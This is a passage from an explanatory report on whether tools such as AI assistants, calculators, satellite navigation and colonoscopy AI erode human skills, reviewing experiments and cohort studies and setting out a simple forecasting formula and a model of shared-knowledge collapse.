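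The second experiment used fractions again, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table shows how people did on the last three problems, after they lost access to the assistant.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
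| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. To keep only people who could do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, because people who could not do fractions could still copy the AI's answers. So the AI group kept more people who were weak at fractions.

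In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. The gap in solved problems fell from 17 points to 6 (an effect size of 0.20), and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that AI use lowers unaided performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lowers persistence, although the reading experiment found both.

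Extra skipping accounts for at most about half the gap in each experiment. People who had used the AI also gave more wrong answers. This could be due to carelessness or lack of practice, because people working alone had just done a dozen similar problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. But the 12% who had the AI and reported not using it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who were not given it. Since neither of these groups used AI, the difference must come from who they were, or from chance. The same factors probably explain some of the poor result among people who asked for answers, even though the groups had scored similarly on the three easy problems.

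These experiments measured a short-term loss of effort mixed with missed practice, not atrophy, since people don't forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes. Participants earned the same however many problems they solved, and some may have been annoyed to lose the AI's help. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and accept that the effect might not last even a few hours. They also suggest it might build up over months of daily use, which would matter much more, but they can't tell from their data whether it does.

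They cite one randomised trial with a longer follow-up, in which Barcaui (2025) found lasting losses of knowledge among undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework.

### Programmers learning a new library

Professional programmers often have to learn an unfamiliar library, a package of reusable code. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once, such as printing a timer every second while other work continues. All knew the programming language Python, but none had used Trio. The researchers randomly gave half a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

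Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports in its summary, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The paper itself gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect size was large (0.74), but with only 26 people in each group the true effect could be much smaller. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

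The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the task and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how the library fails. Losing this skill matters because programmers who supervise AI need it to catch the AI's mistakes.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group at work and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

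| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
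| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, much the same as people without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. Participants chose how to use the AI, and more curious or able programmers may have chosen differently, so these scores don't establish that AI does no harm to people who ask for explanations. Testing that would require an experiment that randomly assigns people to ask for code or for explanations.

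Participants took the quiz right after the task, which the researchers had asked them to finish as fast as they could. The trial therefore measured how people failed to learn a new skill under time pressure. It did not test whether people who let AI write code they already understand lose the ability to write it. Anthropic expects larger effects from newer tools that write and run code on their own, because users spend less time working out what to ask.

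Unaided tests are also becoming harder to run. In the first two pilots of Shen and Tamkin's trial, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then changed recruitment platforms and recorded participants' screens. Liu and colleagues asked their online participants not to use outside help, and any who ignored the request would have distorted the comparison in a direction that is hard to predict.

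### Polish doctors before and after AI

Doctors who have done a task thousands of times are better candidates for skill atrophy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021 the centres installed an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and it was on for some days and off for others.

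Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations done without AI. In the three months before the AI system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, on days when the system was off, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%. Chance alone would rarely produce a fall this large.

However, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effects of other changes between the two periods. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less thoroughly, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

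The second group of patients was also slightly younger. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and in 15% of younger ones, so even a small difference in age matters. But the second group also had more men, who have more adenomas. The result hardly changed when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age. However, they divided patients by age only into under 60 and 60 or over, and they couldn't fully adjust for the reason for the examination because it was missing for more than a third of patients.

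Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, from 39.7% to 27.6% and from 29.4% to 21.0%. At the others they fell from 22.9% to 19.0% and from 21.7% to 20.9%. Part of the larger falls may be regression to the mean, since unusually high rates tend to be followed by more typical ones. That would explain why rates fell further at some centres than at others, but it would explain the overall fall only if the combined rate for all the centres had been unusually high in the first period.

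The results of examinations with AI are the best reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was lower than their rate without AI a few months earlier, although the difference was not quite statistically significant after adjustment. In 20 earlier randomised trials, AI had raised the rate by about 8 percentage points. Perhaps the doctors had become so much less attentive that the AI could not make up for it. Or something else, such as a change in the patients or the workload, may have lowered detection both with and without AI, without any loss of skill.

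Budzyń and colleagues also concluded from the same numbers that if doctors look less carefully on days without AI, trials that compare AI days with other days make AI seem more useful than it is.

Even if AI did cause the fall, it probably didn't do so by eroding the doctors' skills. They had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and three months is a short time to lose skills, particularly as they kept examining patients without AI. The researchers suspected that doctors had become less motivated and less focused when the system was off. Such a lapse could still harm patients, but it might end soon after the AI was withdrawn.

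Showing doctors the same recorded examinations before and after they started using AI would remove the problem that the patients differ between the two periods. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that AI reduces doctors' unaided skill.

### Norwegian doctors after the AI was taken away

A longer Norwegian trial tested how doctors perform after AI assistance is withdrawn. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, with a target of at least 100 examinations in each phase. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which tracks the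 adenoma rate but doesn't need laboratory results.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI, but when Pedersen and colleagues compared each doctor's own results, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same after AI as before it. Overall, the less experienced doctors seemed to keep about half the gain, but the doctors did not contribute equally to the last phase, in which three of the seven carried out only 14, 17 and 25 examinations. The experienced doctors did not improve with AI, and using it did not clearly make them worse.

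The trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For experienced doctors, the plausible results include a fall from 28% to as low as about 23%. Less experienced doctors had their last phase on average 17 months after their first, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some loss. They also saw fewer patients with inflammatory bowel disease at the end. Doctors seldom find polyps in such patients, so the later figures look a little better than they should. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and no group worked without AI throughout. The trial is therefore a before-and-after comparison like the Polish study and shares some of its weaknesses.

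Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If both studies are right, doctors became less watchful while they expected AI's help and recovered once they stopped using it permanently, which would be a short-term loss of effort. The Norwegian study is the better guide to atrophy, and it found none after several months of use.

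The little evidence available suggests that doctors who learn the work with AI from the start do not lose more skill than others, although they might be expected to. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at six doctors' independent work after their training and found better quality measures among those who had trained with AI. With so few doctors, the difference could easily reflect individual talent. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced, although the doctors had three years of practice in which to improve.

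### Months and years of use

The most encouraging result for new staff comes from a call centre, where Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (cited by Shen and Tamkin) found that an AI assistant raised the number of customer problems workers resolved by 15%, with the biggest gains among the less experienced. The assistant suggested replies, which workers could use or ignore. When the software broke down, workers who had been using it still dealt with customers faster than they had before it was introduced, so they had apparently learned something from the suggested replies.

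This is evidence that workers learned while using the tool, under real working conditions and over months. But an outage is short, and speed in answering customers is only part of the job. By contrast, according to Shen and Tamkin, consultants who did data analysis with AI lost the extra ability when they no longer had the AI, and people who wrote better with AI did not write better afterwards. This doesn't show that they lost skills, though, and the consultants may have been no worse at data analysis than before.

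The call-centre workers saw each suggestion and decided whether to send it, whereas the Finnish accountants received a finished tax form. That difference may matter more than whether the tool counts as AI.

Long studies without a comparison group are less helpful. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed between 21 and 36 students and staff at a German institute three times over six months. The share of respondents using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. Participants solved fewer of the harder problems, but they could use ChatGPT on all of them, so the scores don't measure unaided skill.

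Competitive programming offers a longer record because its main contests still test people without AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces hosts practice and online contests but can't enforce a ban on AI. Yao linked the users to the entry lists of two international contests that forbid AI and supervise competitors in person. The patterns suggest that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to support their practice and shut out those who use it to replace practice, even when both groups produce similar work online.

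These programmers chose how to practise, so ambitious ones may both avoid shortcuts and qualify more often. The contests also select a tiny elite, and a contest that always fills its places will look equally competitive even if the average programmer gets worse. Comparing successive years of entrants on equally difficult problems would show more, if the organisers reuse some problems or can calibrate new ones against old ones.

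## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the cases by who lost the skill, how much they lost, how long it took and what happened when someone tried to restore it. It leaves out everyday wayfinding, because nobody has measured how that has changed.

| Tool and skill | Who lost it | Size of loss | Time | Attempt to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculators; English pupils' unaided arithmetic | No clear loss | Number and decimals level, fractions down | About 20 years | Calculator ban in tests from 2014; effect unknown |
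| Calculators and a teaching reform; Dutch written multiplication and division | Each new class of pupils | 1.25 standard deviations | 17 years | Long division partly returned; scores stopped falling but did not recover |
| Calculators and changes in teaching; French written arithmetic | Each new class of pupils | 1.2 to 1.4 standard deviations | 30 years | New plan in 2018, new curricula from 2024; too early to judge |
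| Calculators; American pupils' unaided arithmetic | Mainly seventeen-year-olds, in fractions | 11 percentage points in fractions; small changes in whole numbers | 17 years | Teachers' council softened its advice in 2000; effect unknown |
| Satellite positioning; star navigation in the US Navy | New officers and the Navy's schools | Nearly all training; officers' accuracy unmeasured | 8 years | Some training returned from 2011; accuracy still unmeasured |
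| Cockpit automation; airline pilots' manual skills | Individual pilots | Small in hand flying; 15 of 16 made errors navigating without the computer | Unknown | Practice rules and simulator sessions slow the loss |
| Accounting software; records of fixed assets | Individuals and their firm | Unmeasured | 7 years | Firm dropped the software; staff recovered much of the skill in two years |
| AI in colonoscopy; finding growths | Possibly Polish doctors | From 28.4% to 22.4% of patients in Poland; no clear loss in Norway | Months | Norwegian doctors stopped using AI and did about as well as before |
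| Chatbots; learning mathematics or a programming library | Learners | 0.2 standard deviations in mathematics, 0.74 in programming | One session | Hints instead of answers removed the loss in mathematics |

The largest measured losses are in Dutch and French schools, where each new class learned less than earlier ones, so skills declined without anyone having to forget them. The chatbot losses were measured in single sessions, so multiplying one lesson's loss by the number of lessons in a school career would be a mistake.

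How widely a tool spread poorly predicts how much skill people lost. American nine-year-olds got better at unaided arithmetic in the 1980s, even though most had access to a calculator. In the Netherlands, teachers restricted calculators, but written division still declined sharply among pupils.

### Five conditions for keeping a skill

If the spread of a tool doesn't decide whether people keep a skill, the circumstances around it may. People might keep the skill because someone tests them without the tool, other work gives them practice, or later learning depends on it. They might also keep it because the tool's failures are serious and easy to notice, or because there are still people who can teach it. The entries below are rough judgements.

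| Case | Skill | Tested without tool | Practised in other work | Needed for later learning | Tool failure costly and visible | Teachers remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | Held | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Netherlands | Fell | In sample surveys | Less and less | Yes | No | Yes |
| France | Fell | In sample surveys | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| United States | Mostly held | In sample surveys | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
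| US Navy | Fell | No | No | No | Costly, seldom visible | Outside the Navy |
| Pilots, hand flying | Mostly held | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilots, navigating and finding faults | Weak | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accountants | Fell | No | No | No | Costly, visible late | Few |
| Doctors | Unclear | No | Yes | No | Costly, seldom visible | Yes |
| Learners with chatbots | Not learned | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

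Star navigation provides the best evidence that testing matters. The Navy stopped teaching it, while the Merchant Marine Academy, whose graduates faced an exam in it, kept teaching it. But Dutch and French pupils' scores fell over decades even though they took tests without calculators. Those tests sampled pupils to inform ministries, so a school risked little by teaching less written division. Testing also failed to protect Turkish pupils, who did worse on an exam without AI minutes after practising with it. A test probably protects a skill only if a poor result matters to the people who decide how much to practise and reaches them in time to change their habits.

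Whether people kept practising a skill in the course of other work explains several cases. Short-haul pilots, who fly more often, followed radio beams more accurately than long-haul pilots. Dutch pupils kept their recall of multiplication facts, which mental arithmetic uses constantly, but lost skill in the long calculations that other schoolwork seldom needs. However, French pupils got worse even at addition, which most other arithmetic relies on. The Polish doctors don't fit the explanation either if their decline was real, because they kept practising without AI.

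The weakest condition is that later learning depends on the skill. Dutch and French pupils needed written calculation for later mathematics as much as English pupils did, and still lost much of it. Schools can let pupils move on without the skill, as they did with some remedial students in San Diego who had perfect grades. Dependence may protect simple facts better than long procedures. *Calculating Machines in Schools* (1977), by the Scottish Central Committee on Mathematics, argued that multiplication tables mattered as much as ever, partly because pupils also need to see that 35 is 7 × 5, and a calculator is much less useful for that. But the committee would not have minded if a generation had only a general idea of how to work out 2,876.52 ÷ 346.9 on paper.

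The risk of serious failure did not prevent most of the losses. The Navy gave up star navigation because satellites hardly ever failed, even though a lost ship is a disaster. The accountants were legally responsible for their software's figures but rarely checked them. English and American pupils mostly kept their arithmetic, even though a broken calculator does a child almost no harm. Visible failures seem to matter more as a reason to restore a skill after it is lost. The Finnish firm retrained its staff once the tax office began asking questions.

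Having people who can still teach a skill also matters mainly for recovering it. Many Dutch teachers still taught long division in 2004, yet pupils divided far worse than earlier ones. But the Navy and the Finnish firm could both get help from outsiders when they wanted a skill back. If the Navy had waited another thirty years and the Merchant Marine Academy had also stopped teaching the skill, the Navy would probably have had to relearn it from books.

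These patterns are easy to find when the outcomes are already known, and ten cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions that often occur together. A fairer test would be to have people who don't know the outcomes rate the conditions in further cases, using descriptions that leave out the endings, and then check whether their ratings predict what happened.

### Square roots and logarithm tables

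Schools also dropped some skills that hardly anyone wanted back, and a forecaster who ignores these will underestimate how often a loss is permanent.

One example is finding square roots by hand. To find the square root of 1,369, a pupil splits the number into pairs of digits, 13 and 69. The largest whole number whose square is no more than 13 is 3, so 3 is the first digit of the answer. Subtracting its square, 9, from 13 leaves 4, and bringing down 69 makes 469. The pupil then doubles the 3 to get 6 and looks for the largest digit that can fill both gaps in 6_ × _ without the product going over 469. Since 67 × 7 is exactly 469, the second digit is 7 and the answer is 37.

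In the blog post *Computing Square Roots* (Computational Complexity, 2007), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalled learning to compute square roots by hand in the mid-1970s, in "probably the last generation to do so", and quickly forgetting how. He added that almost nobody had used the method even fifty years before the post, when people had slide rules and tables. Schools therefore kept teaching it for about two decades after it had lost its practical use.

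People who no longer know the method can still find square roots. Readers of the post pointed out that anyone who can divide can guess the root, divide the number by the guess, and average the guess and the result. For 1,369, a first guess of 40 gives 37.11 after one round and 37.0002 after two. *Unusual Long Division*, on the mathematics problem website NRICH, now presents the old method as a curiosity and mentions that schools sometimes use trial and improvement instead. Guessing and averaging works only while people can still divide, so losing one skill can make another more important.

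Logarithm tables were themselves a tool. Barling's *Investigations Into the Introduction of Logarithm Tables in Victoria* describes their arrival in Australian schools in the early twentieth century. The tables turn multiplication into addition. To multiply 7 by 9, a pupil looks up their logarithms, 0.845 and 0.954, adds them to get 1.799, and looks up 0.799 in reverse to find about 6.3. The 1 before the decimal point means the answer is between 10 and 100, so it is 63. The Scottish committee saw no point in teaching this method once pupils had calculators, though it kept logarithms in the syllabus as a mathematical idea.

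Plenty of teachers still knew each skill, but neither skill met the other conditions for being kept. Schools restored neither one because nobody had a pressing reason to. India may have been an exception. One reader of Fortnow's post reported that pupils there still used printed tables, and no calculators, until university. This is only one comment, but it fits the view that excluding the newer tool can preserve an older skill.

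Experts expected long division to go the same way. Richard Anderson, president of the Mathematical Association of America, predicted in Education Week's *New Technology To Render Long Division Dead as a Dodo Bird* (1982) that paper long division would probably die out and that calculating square roots by hand would be largely out of date. He was right about square roots. Leinwand (1994), in *It's Time To Abandon Computational Algorithms*, called the square-root method "gone and not missed" and wanted schools to drop written procedures for all four operations. But Dutch textbooks later brought long division back, and American reformers met strong opposition from parents and mathematicians. A skill has more defenders when parents remember using it, and many adults were still dividing on paper when calculators arrived, though adults had given up square roots by hand long before.

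### The abacus

An abacus can strengthen mental arithmetic, whereas people feared that calculators would weaken it. It shows a number as beads in columns for ones, tens, hundreds and so on. Pupils in several Asian countries first learn to calculate by moving the beads, then by imagining an abacus and moving its beads in their heads. They no longer need the abacus because they have carried out every step themselves.

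In *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format*, Barner, Alvarez and colleagues (2016) tested this training with 204 children, aged five to seven at the start, at a charitable school in Vadodara, India. They randomly assigned about half to three hours a week of abacus training and the rest to three extra hours a week of ordinary mathematics. After three years, the abacus group scored 0.60 standard deviations higher in arithmetic, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 73rd.

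The training probably caused much less than that. The abacus group happened to start about 0.4 standard deviations ahead on the same test. Its scores grew faster than the control group's, but mainly among children who began with better spatial working memory, the ability to hold positions in mind. The training produced no lasting improvement in that ability or in other basic ones. Wang (2020), in *A Review of the Effects of Abacus Training on Cognitive Functions*, was more hopeful about gains in working memory, but this randomised trial is better evidence than comparisons with children who chose to train.

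A shorter trial, *A one-year classroom-randomized trial of mental abacus instruction* (Barner, Athanasopoulou and colleagues, 2018), found no significant advantage in calculation among American first- and second-graders. So the abacus is modest evidence that a tool can build a skill, given years of lessons designed to make the tool unnecessary. Few people use calculators or chatbots that way, although some pupils in England's calculator project came close by trying to predict each answer before it appeared on the display.

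### Is AI like the calculator?

The best argument for the comparison is that mathematics teachers adapted to a machine that could do their pupils' exercises. Kristen Howard, a librarian trained as a historian, makes this argument for the American Historical Association (2026). In her account, mathematics courses introduce the calculator after pupils have worked by hand and can recognise a wrong answer. History courses could likewise teach students to read sources closely in class before assignments invite them to use AI and criticise its output.

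Teachers wanted pupils to learn the relevant mathematics before using calculators, though they disagreed about when to allow them. The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics' *Groping and Hoping for a Consensus on Calculator Use* (1999) reported a poll of readers in which most favoured that order. Among those who named a starting point, 69 would have allowed calculators from the beginning, while 38 would have waited until after Grade 8. California's draft guidelines recommended no calculators before Grade 6.

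Schools took decades to settle the order in which pupils learn arithmetic by hand and start using calculators. A rule about when pupils may use a tool protects a skill only if schools also keep teaching that skill, which Dutch schools did not do enough with written division. Schools could set such a rule for AI and keep teaching the skills involved, so the calculator is still a useful precedent for what institutions can do.

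The strongest objection is that a language model covers many skills at once. A calculator user still has to decide which sum to do, and the English pupils who could not say how many coaches they needed failed at that step. A chatbot can take the question in words and return a finished answer. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue in *AI as Part of Self* that AI can combine finding, filtering and drawing together information, tasks that earlier tools left partly to people. People may therefore lose the practice they get in the course of other work. Pupils who stopped doing long division still read problems and planned solutions, but a pupil who has a chatbot write an essay may practise none of the skills involved.

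Guest's *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) classes the abacus as enhancing skill, the calculator as a neutral replacement for adults who can already calculate but harmful to children who can't, and language models used for essay writing as harmful and deskilling. This classification comes from analysing the relationship between people and tools, not from testing anyone. It is too sweeping as a general verdict on AI, since undergraduates who used AI mostly to explain difficult ideas learned more than those without it.

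People are also worse at checking a tool's answers than supporters of the comparison assume. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, gave students an on-screen calculator that secretly added 15% to two answers. For 1,994 − 1,942 it showed 60 instead of 52, and only 20 of the 94 students who used it overrode or checked the answer. For 6,766 ÷ 12 it showed 648 instead of 563.83, and 8 of 109 overrode or checked it. Students with better number skills noticed more often. In a later experiment, rewards for good performance made students more accurate overall but no more suspicious of the calculator.

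Novices therefore miss calculator errors too. But a real calculator almost never makes one unless the user presses a wrong key, while a chatbot can give a wrong answer to a clear question. Better models make fewer mistakes, but people may then stop looking for the ones that remain, as the accountants did with their software.

AI is also harder than calculators to keep out of homework, though the problem isn't new. Everill (2025), in *Once It Was Pocket Calculators Altering the Teaching of Math*, quotes a school administrator who worried in 1976 that schools would avoid the question "because the kid has them anyway". But teachers could ask for written working, which a calculator could not produce. Everill adds that schools came to rely on a graphing calculator that has barely changed since 2004, partly because teachers wanted a limited device they could allow in tests. AI keeps changing, and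 companies market it for homework. Supervised exams can still exclude it, but they can't replace the practice pupils used to get at home.

Families took up calculators about as quickly as chatbots, so the speed of chatbot adoption is a weaker objection to the comparison than it looks. The Christian Science Monitor's *The slide rule* dates the first scientific pocket calculator to 1972, at $395, and reports that the leading American slide-rule maker had stopped making slide rules by 1975. Some calculators cost $8 by 1976, according to Everill, and in 1977 the Scottish committee thought most senior pupils might soon own one. Schools adopted calculators much more slowly, which gave teachers two decades to argue about rules while children went on calculating by hand.

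Calculators could also take over only part of schoolwork, because pupils still had to know which operation a problem called for. The Scottish committee had noticed that tables and slide rules caused little alarm because a child needed a fair amount of arithmetic to use them, while even quite young children could use a calculator. A chatbot requires less still, since its user need not know which operation to choose. The calculator is therefore a reasonable guide to what may happen to arithmetic and other skills that pupils practise under a teacher's eye, but a poorer guide to essay writing and research, which students mostly practise alone.

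## How a long-run forecast can be calculated

Past cases suggest which skills are at risk. A simple way to turn that judgement into a number for a particular year is to divide adults into those who grew up before the tool and those who grew up with it, then track how each group's share of the adult population changes.

Suppose everyone spends L years as an adult, and equally many people enter and leave adulthood each year. After t years, newcomers make up t/L of all adults. Let a be the share of the original adults who had the skill when the tool arrived, b the share of newcomers who have it, and δ (delta) the yearly rate at which the original adults lose it through disuse. The share of all adults with the skill is then:

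(1 − t/L) · a · e^(−δt) + (t/L) · b

The term e^(−δt) is the fraction of the originally skilled adults who still have the skill. If δ is 0.03, about 3% of those who still have the skill lose it each year, and 74% of the original group still have it after ten years. The formula works up to year L, when the last of the original adults leave the population.

In an invented case, adult life lasts 50 years and 80% of adults can do long division on paper when calculators arrive. Schools cut back their teaching of it at once, so only 40% of new adults can do it. After ten years, the original adults make up four-fifths of the adult population. If nobody forgets the skill, they contribute 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percentage points and the new adults contribute 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 points, so 72% of adults can do long division. The table shows the share of adults with the skill at four rates of forgetting, two of which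 (0.004 and 0.07) come from research on school algebra.

| Yearly loss δ | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.004 | 69% | 56% | 40% |
| 0.03 | 55% | 39% | 40% |
| 0.07 | 40% | 27% | 40% |

### Slow losses and fast ones

If the skill of school-leavers halves overnight and nobody forgets what they have learned, the adult average falls by only 0.8 percentage points a year. Two surveys of 1,000 adults each would have to be four or five years apart for the fall to exceed sampling error. After ten years the average is down only 8 points, although young adults are 40 points behind their predecessors.

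Such a loss is just as slow to undo. If schools restored their old teaching after ten years, so that 80% of newcomers had the skill again, the adult average would stay at 72% for another forty years. The ten year-groups who missed out would still be in the population during that time.

Disuse lowers the average much faster than changes in schooling do because it affects every adult at once. With δ at 0.03, the average at first falls by 3.2 points a year, four times as fast as when nobody forgets. A forecaster can tell the two kinds of loss apart by testing different age groups. A drop among 18-year-olds suggests a change in schooling, while a drop among 45-year-olds who learned the skill before the tool arrived suggests disuse.

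The formula also assumes that newcomers never forget. That is why, with δ at 0.03, the share falls to about 36% around year 35 and then climbs back to 40%. The share recovers because these newcomers replace older adults who have forgotten the skill, not because anyone relearns it. If newcomers forgot at the same 3% a year after leaving school, their contribution would be b(1 − e^(−δt))/(δL) instead of (t/L) · b, and the share would be 33% after 25 years and 21% after 50. The assumption is reasonable if the newcomers who learn the skill are mostly those who go on using it. Otherwise, the forecast is too optimistic.

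### How quickly adults forget

Studies of training suggest very fast forgetting. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports on skills that involve movement, estimates that people lose half of their gains in accuracy in about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed in about 13 months. Since δ equals 0.693 divided by the half-life in years, it is about 1.3 for accuracy and 0.64 for speed. Even the lower figure is more than twenty times the 0.03 in the example.

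Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, found that performance had dropped by 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice, enough to take an average trainee from the 50th percentile to the 8th. Mental tasks declined more than physical ones, which suggests arithmetic could be vulnerable. But the result may overstate the loss for arithmetic, because 88% of the data came from laboratories, where people typically trained only until they reached a set standard. Children practise arithmetic for years, and earlier reviews had identified practice beyond initial mastery as the most important influence on how much people retain.

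School algebra is a closer comparison. The psychologists Harry Bahrick and Lynda Hall tested more than 1,000 people for a study published in 1991, and some of them had taken algebra as long as 74 years earlier, according to the American Federation of Teachers' *Do Students Remember What They Learn in School?* The economist Bryan Caplan described the results for Econlib (2012). Among people whose studies had ended with calculus, the average score fell from 90% to 75% over fifty years, which gives a δ of about 0.004. Within ten years, people who never took calculus lost roughly half their lead over pupils who had not yet studied algebra, which gives a δ of about 0.07.

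The two rates are not quite comparable, because the calculus group's rate describes its whole score and the other group's describes a lead. If people with no algebra scored 30% by guessing, the calculus group's lead over them would have shrunk from 60 points to 45, and its δ would be closer to 0.006, still less than a tenth of the other group's rate.

Later use of algebra does not explain the gap, since about nine in ten people in both groups reported using it little or not at all. Nor does ability seem to be the main reason. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that, according to the study's abstract, people who did equally well in the original course later forgot at different rates, and that grades and SAT scores hardly affected the rate. People who choose calculus may still like mathematics more. According to Education Week's *Psychologist Examines Retention of Mathematical Knowledge* (1991),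 Bahrick's explanation was that spreading learning over a longer period greatly increases how much people keep for life. Calculus students had kept using algebra through several more years of study.

If Bahrick was right, adults who learned written division before calculators, and used it through years of further mathematics, should forget it at roughly the slower rate. Pupils who study it only briefly because a calculator is available would forget it faster. Cutting practice in schools would then lower b and also make the remaining skilled newcomers forget faster. Assuming that they never forget would therefore be least safe where schools have cut practice the most.

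A constant δ is a simplification, because people forget quickly at first and then much more slowly. Ridgeway, Mozer and Bowles (2017) cite research in which medical students forgot 25% to 35% of their basic science within a year and 80% to 85% within 25 years. A δ of about 0.36 matches the first year but would leave almost nothing after 25 years, while a δ of about 0.07 matches the 25-year figure but would predict a loss of only 7% in the first year.

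Some knowledge may hardly fade at all. *Semantic memory content in permastore* (1984) studied 733 people who had learned Spanish at school and found that the level they originally reached predicted what they retained throughout the next fifty years, even though most had barely practised since. Suppose that a quarter of the original adults in the invented case lose the skill within a few years and the rest keep it for life. The share of all adults with the skill is then 56% after ten years and 50% after 25, compared with 55% and 39% under steady forgetting at 3% a year. The two cases would be hard to distinguish in a survey in year ten, though they differ by 11 percentage points by year 25.

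No study has settled which curve fits written arithmetic. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) says definitive answers about how much skill people keep after disuse are elusive, and attributes this to flaws in design, measurement and analysis. Adults who own calculators still do some sums in their heads, so rates for complete disuse probably overstate their losses. A sensible forecast would try several values between 0.004 and 0.07 and report the whole range.

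### Accurate advice and shared knowledge

In the cohort model, the forecaster chooses b and δ. Several models published in 2026 are meant to explain how such numbers might change as people use AI.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, consider knowledge that people build together. A doctor, for example, needs both general medical knowledge and knowledge of the particular patient, and gains both by studying cases. The doctor is rewarded for treating the patient well. Any general knowledge the doctor adds mostly helps other doctors, so doctors ignore that benefit when deciding how hard to study. An AI that gives accurate advice about each patient removes much of the reason to study, so doctors add less to the general knowledge that everyone uses.

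Acemoglu and colleagues measure shared knowledge, X, as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of people's uncertainty. It changes from one period to the next as follows:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λ · I · e) + Σ²

Here e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much each unit of effort adds, and Σ² is how much the world changes, which makes old knowledge outdated. Suppose X is 4 and Σ² is 0.1. New learning worth 2.67 keeps X at 4, since 1/(4 + 2.67) + 0.1 = 0.25 = 1/4. If effort halves, X falls to about 3.5 in the next period. Details about a patient are less useful to a doctor who understands less medicine, so studying becomes less worthwhile and effort falls again.

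Whether this spiral can end at zero depends on how strongly effort responds to reward. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10% cut in the reward for studying reduces effort by about a third. If people respond more strongly, shared knowledge always collapses once AI accuracy passes a certain level. Below that level, it survives only if it starts high enough. If people respond less strongly, better AI lowers shared knowledge but does not create this risk of collapse. The figure of 4 depends on the equations Acemoglu and colleagues chose. It rises to 8 in one of their extensions, where a person's contribution to shared knowledge grows only with the square root of effort.

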